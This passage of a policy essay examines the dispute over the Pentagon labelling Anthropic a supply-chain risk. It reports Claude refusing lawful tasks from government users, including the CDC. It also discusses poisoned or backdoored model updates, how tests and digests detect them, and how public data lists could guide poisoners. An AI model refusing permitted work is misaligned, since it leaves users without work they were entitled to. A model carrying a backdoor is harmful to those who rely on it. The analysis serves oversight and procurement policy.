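| Anthropic: a deployed model stays the same | Partly, by comparing old and new answers | Yes, by comparing digests, if the hardware is sound |
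| Pentagon: Claude may refuse lawful military tasks | Yes, by giving it those tasks | No |
| Pentagon: a new version could be poisoned | Only if a test sets off the backdoor or picks up its side effects | No, because the digest would identify the poisoned model |
| Anthropic: it would not sabotage its own model | No | No |

Refusals are the easiest of these to test, because a model that refuses a type of task will usually do so whenever someone asks. A few thousand realistic tasks without a refusal would show that refusals are rare in that kind of work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered refusals while using Claude for its work. The agency had the commercial version, and according to the California court, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, by contrast, exist only in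 the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

### What the courts decided

The California court ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. It held that the first law, section 3252 of title 10, is about covert acts by an adversary, and that the Pentagon had no articulable reason to expect any from Anthropic. The court accepted that many defence vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and it didn't claim that tests would catch them. But it objected to treating this risk as a reason to exclude one vendor.

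A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. That law's definition of supply chain risk covers manipulation by "any person", whereas section 3252 refers to "an adversary". The majority pointed out that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

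Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This reasoning does not depend on whether tests could find hidden sabotage, because Anthropic had openly described the restrictions that worried the majority.

The court came closest to discussing testing in its answer about the kill switch. It said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The technical point is right, because a test result for one version doesn't carry over to the next. The Pentagon could keep using the old version while it tests the new one, but not for long without falling behind.

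The law also allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", but a department that doubts a vendor may not have to show that it tried to settle the doubt with more testing. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, words such as "sabotage" in the definition show that Congress meant deceptive acts, and the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

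If the ruling stands, it gives vendors a reason to be less open. Anthropic told its customer about its restrictions and lost the customer. Another company might train similar restrictions into its model and not disclose them, which would leave the Pentagon worse informed than before.

### Whether disclosure is worth requiring

The vendor writes all of these documents, and a company willing to plant a backdoor will also be willing to sign a false certificate. The documents therefore offer the least protection against the most capable adversary.

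A vendor's certifications have some value even if the vendor is dishonest, because most of its employees won't be part of the deception. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly deceives the US government to get paid can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million to settle a case, brought by a former Raytheon engineering director, over claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in its defence contracts. An engineer who noticed an unexplained training run would have a similar incentive to report it if the company had certified that no such run took place. The act doesn't punish honest ignorance, though, so a vendor that unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would owe nothing under it.

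Access records probably deter insiders more than certificates deter vendors. An employee takes a much bigger risk by tampering with a model if they know that every change they make to the weights is recorded under their name in a log they can't edit. This deters tampering even if investigators never read the log.

Vendors object that detailed disclosure would give away trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, because a model's quality depends partly on the choice and mixture of its training data. xAI sued California on these grounds at the end of 2025 over the state's transparency law. The objection is stronger against public summaries, which competitors can read, than against giving records in confidence to a defence ministry, which already handles secret aircraft and missile designs.

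Disclosure can also help attackers. With a public list of the domains a vendor scrapes, an outsider would know where to post poisoned comments. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the people with access to the weights to decide whom to bribe or threaten. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would bring such information from all the largest vendors together in one department, where hackers could steal it. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The Pentagon could reduce the danger by asking for the number of people with access and their roles, and leaving the names with the vendor until investigators need them.

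The cost of disclosure falls hardest on small companies. A frontier laboratory can pay a team to keep records for the Pentagon, but a firm of 20 people that adapts an open model for drones may struggle to. Exempting small firms entirely would still be a mistake, because a drone's model can be as dangerous as a chatbot. Small firms can usually write a bill of materials cheaply, since they start from someone else's model and add a modest amount of data. They could also record the address and date of each document they add, which costs little if they set this up before collecting the data.

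Public summaries do very little to help a military buyer detect poisoning, but the vendor's private records can help a good deal once the buyer has something to look for. A contract could require the vendor to keep page-level records of its data and tamper-proof logs of who changed the weights. It could let assessors into the company to compare a sample of those records with what is on the servers. It could also require the vendor to say within 72 hours whether a particular page, or anything close to it, was used to train the buyer's model.
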